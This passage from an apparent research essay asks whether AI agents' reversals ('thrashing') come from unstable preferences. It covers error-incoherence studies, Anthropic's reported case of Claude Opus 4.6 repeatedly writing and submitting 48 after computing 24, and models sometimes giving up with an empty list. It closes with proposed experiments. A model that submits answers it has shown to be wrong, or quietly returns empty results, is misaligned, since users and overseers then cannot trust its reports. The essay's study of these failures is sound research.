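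Across the models Hägele and colleagues tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. When the researchers split the attempts at each task by length, the longer ones were more incoherent even though average scores were similar, so task difficulty doesn't seem to be the only reason. Larger models were less incoherent on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones.

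Error-incoherence does not measure thrashing. If an agent swaps two versions back and forth in the same way in all 30 runs and always submits the same wrong version, its error-incoherence is 0. An agent that makes one edit per run and is correct in half the runs scores 0.5 on a single test without reversing anything.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are likely to be inconsistent and not to reflect any stable goal. Variance in the results doesn't show that a stable goal is missing, because an agent can pursue one goal in every run and differ only in how well its randomly chosen methods work. Their approach is most useful here as a warning about randomness. When separate runs of a task end very differently, researchers should apply the sampling test before attributing a reversal within one run to a preference.

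### Answer thrashing

In a few training transcripts, models appear to be in conflict over which answer to give. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls this "answer thrashing". In its example, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It reached the equation −½*S* = −12 and correctly worked out that *S* = 24, but then wrote that the answer was 48. Many times over, it noticed the mistake, corrected it and wrote 48 again. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", suggested that a demon had possessed it, and gave 48 as its final answer.

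The proposed cause is the problem's wrong answer label in the training data, which meant that training had rewarded the model for answering 48. Anthropic's researchers traced this answer through the model's internal activity to a feature that promotes saying "48", which was already active while the model read the problem. Another tool, which translates internal activity into text, produced a description of 48 as the problem's standard answer. Anthropic did not observe such distressed reasoning in ordinary pilot use.

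The later card for Mythos Preview reports thrashing in around 0.01% of transcripts, about 70% less often in that model's training than in Opus 4.6's, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also found thrashing on things such as variable names in code, where no wrong answer label was involved, and now attributes the behaviour more generally to memorised sequences. The model usually recovers, but sometimes it gives up and returns something like an empty list.

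A conflict between a learned response and a calculation explains these reversals more simply than a conflict between a trained preference for the rewarded answer and a preference for the correct one. The model's output never included an argument that 48 was correct. Each time the model did the calculation it got 24, and it treated 48 as a slip. The early activity of the "48" feature fits a memorised response better than a change of mind during the work. It is also hard to see what outcome a model would be pursuing by writing the wrong variable name.

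The internal evidence comes largely from one transcript, so further tests would help. Researchers could change the numbers in the triangle problem, so that the memorised answer no longer fits the wording, and see whether the thrashing stops. They could also suppress the "48" feature and sample again. If the model then wrote 24 and stayed with it, a conflict of preferences would explain little of the thrashing.

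Signs of distress also do not show whether a reversal came from unstable preferences. In 40 examples from Mythos Preview, internal patterns associated with stubbornness and outrage rose when the model first wrote the wrong answer and returned to normal when it recovered. One might expect this from a model that has a steady preference for one result but cannot produce it. Similar patterns appeared in a run where a command-line tool returned no output and the model made 847 attempts to get round the problem, although its goal of answering the question had apparently not changed.

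### Measuring both in the same agents

The most direct evidence would be a correlation between how often agents reverse themselves and how inconsistently they answer questions about their preferences. The studies by Chawla, Ford and Abels and their colleagues did not count reversals in long tasks, while *DeLoop*, *TIDE* and Liu and colleagues counted wasted or undone work without separately measuring the same agents' preferences. The Mythos Preview card comes closer, reporting that the model thrashes less than Opus 4.6 and that more recent models answer repeated choices more consistently. But newer models differ in many other ways, and the card does not link the two findings in individual runs.

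A better study would give several models the same tasks and save each run before and after every reverted edit. The researchers would state the facts to copies of the agent and ask which of the two results it prefers. They would ask the same question at matched points where the agent had reversed nothing. If reversals came from unstable preferences, the answers should change more often across a reversal than across an ordinary step. Reverted edits are common enough for such a study, but answer thrashing, which occurs in about one transcript in 10,000, is too rare.
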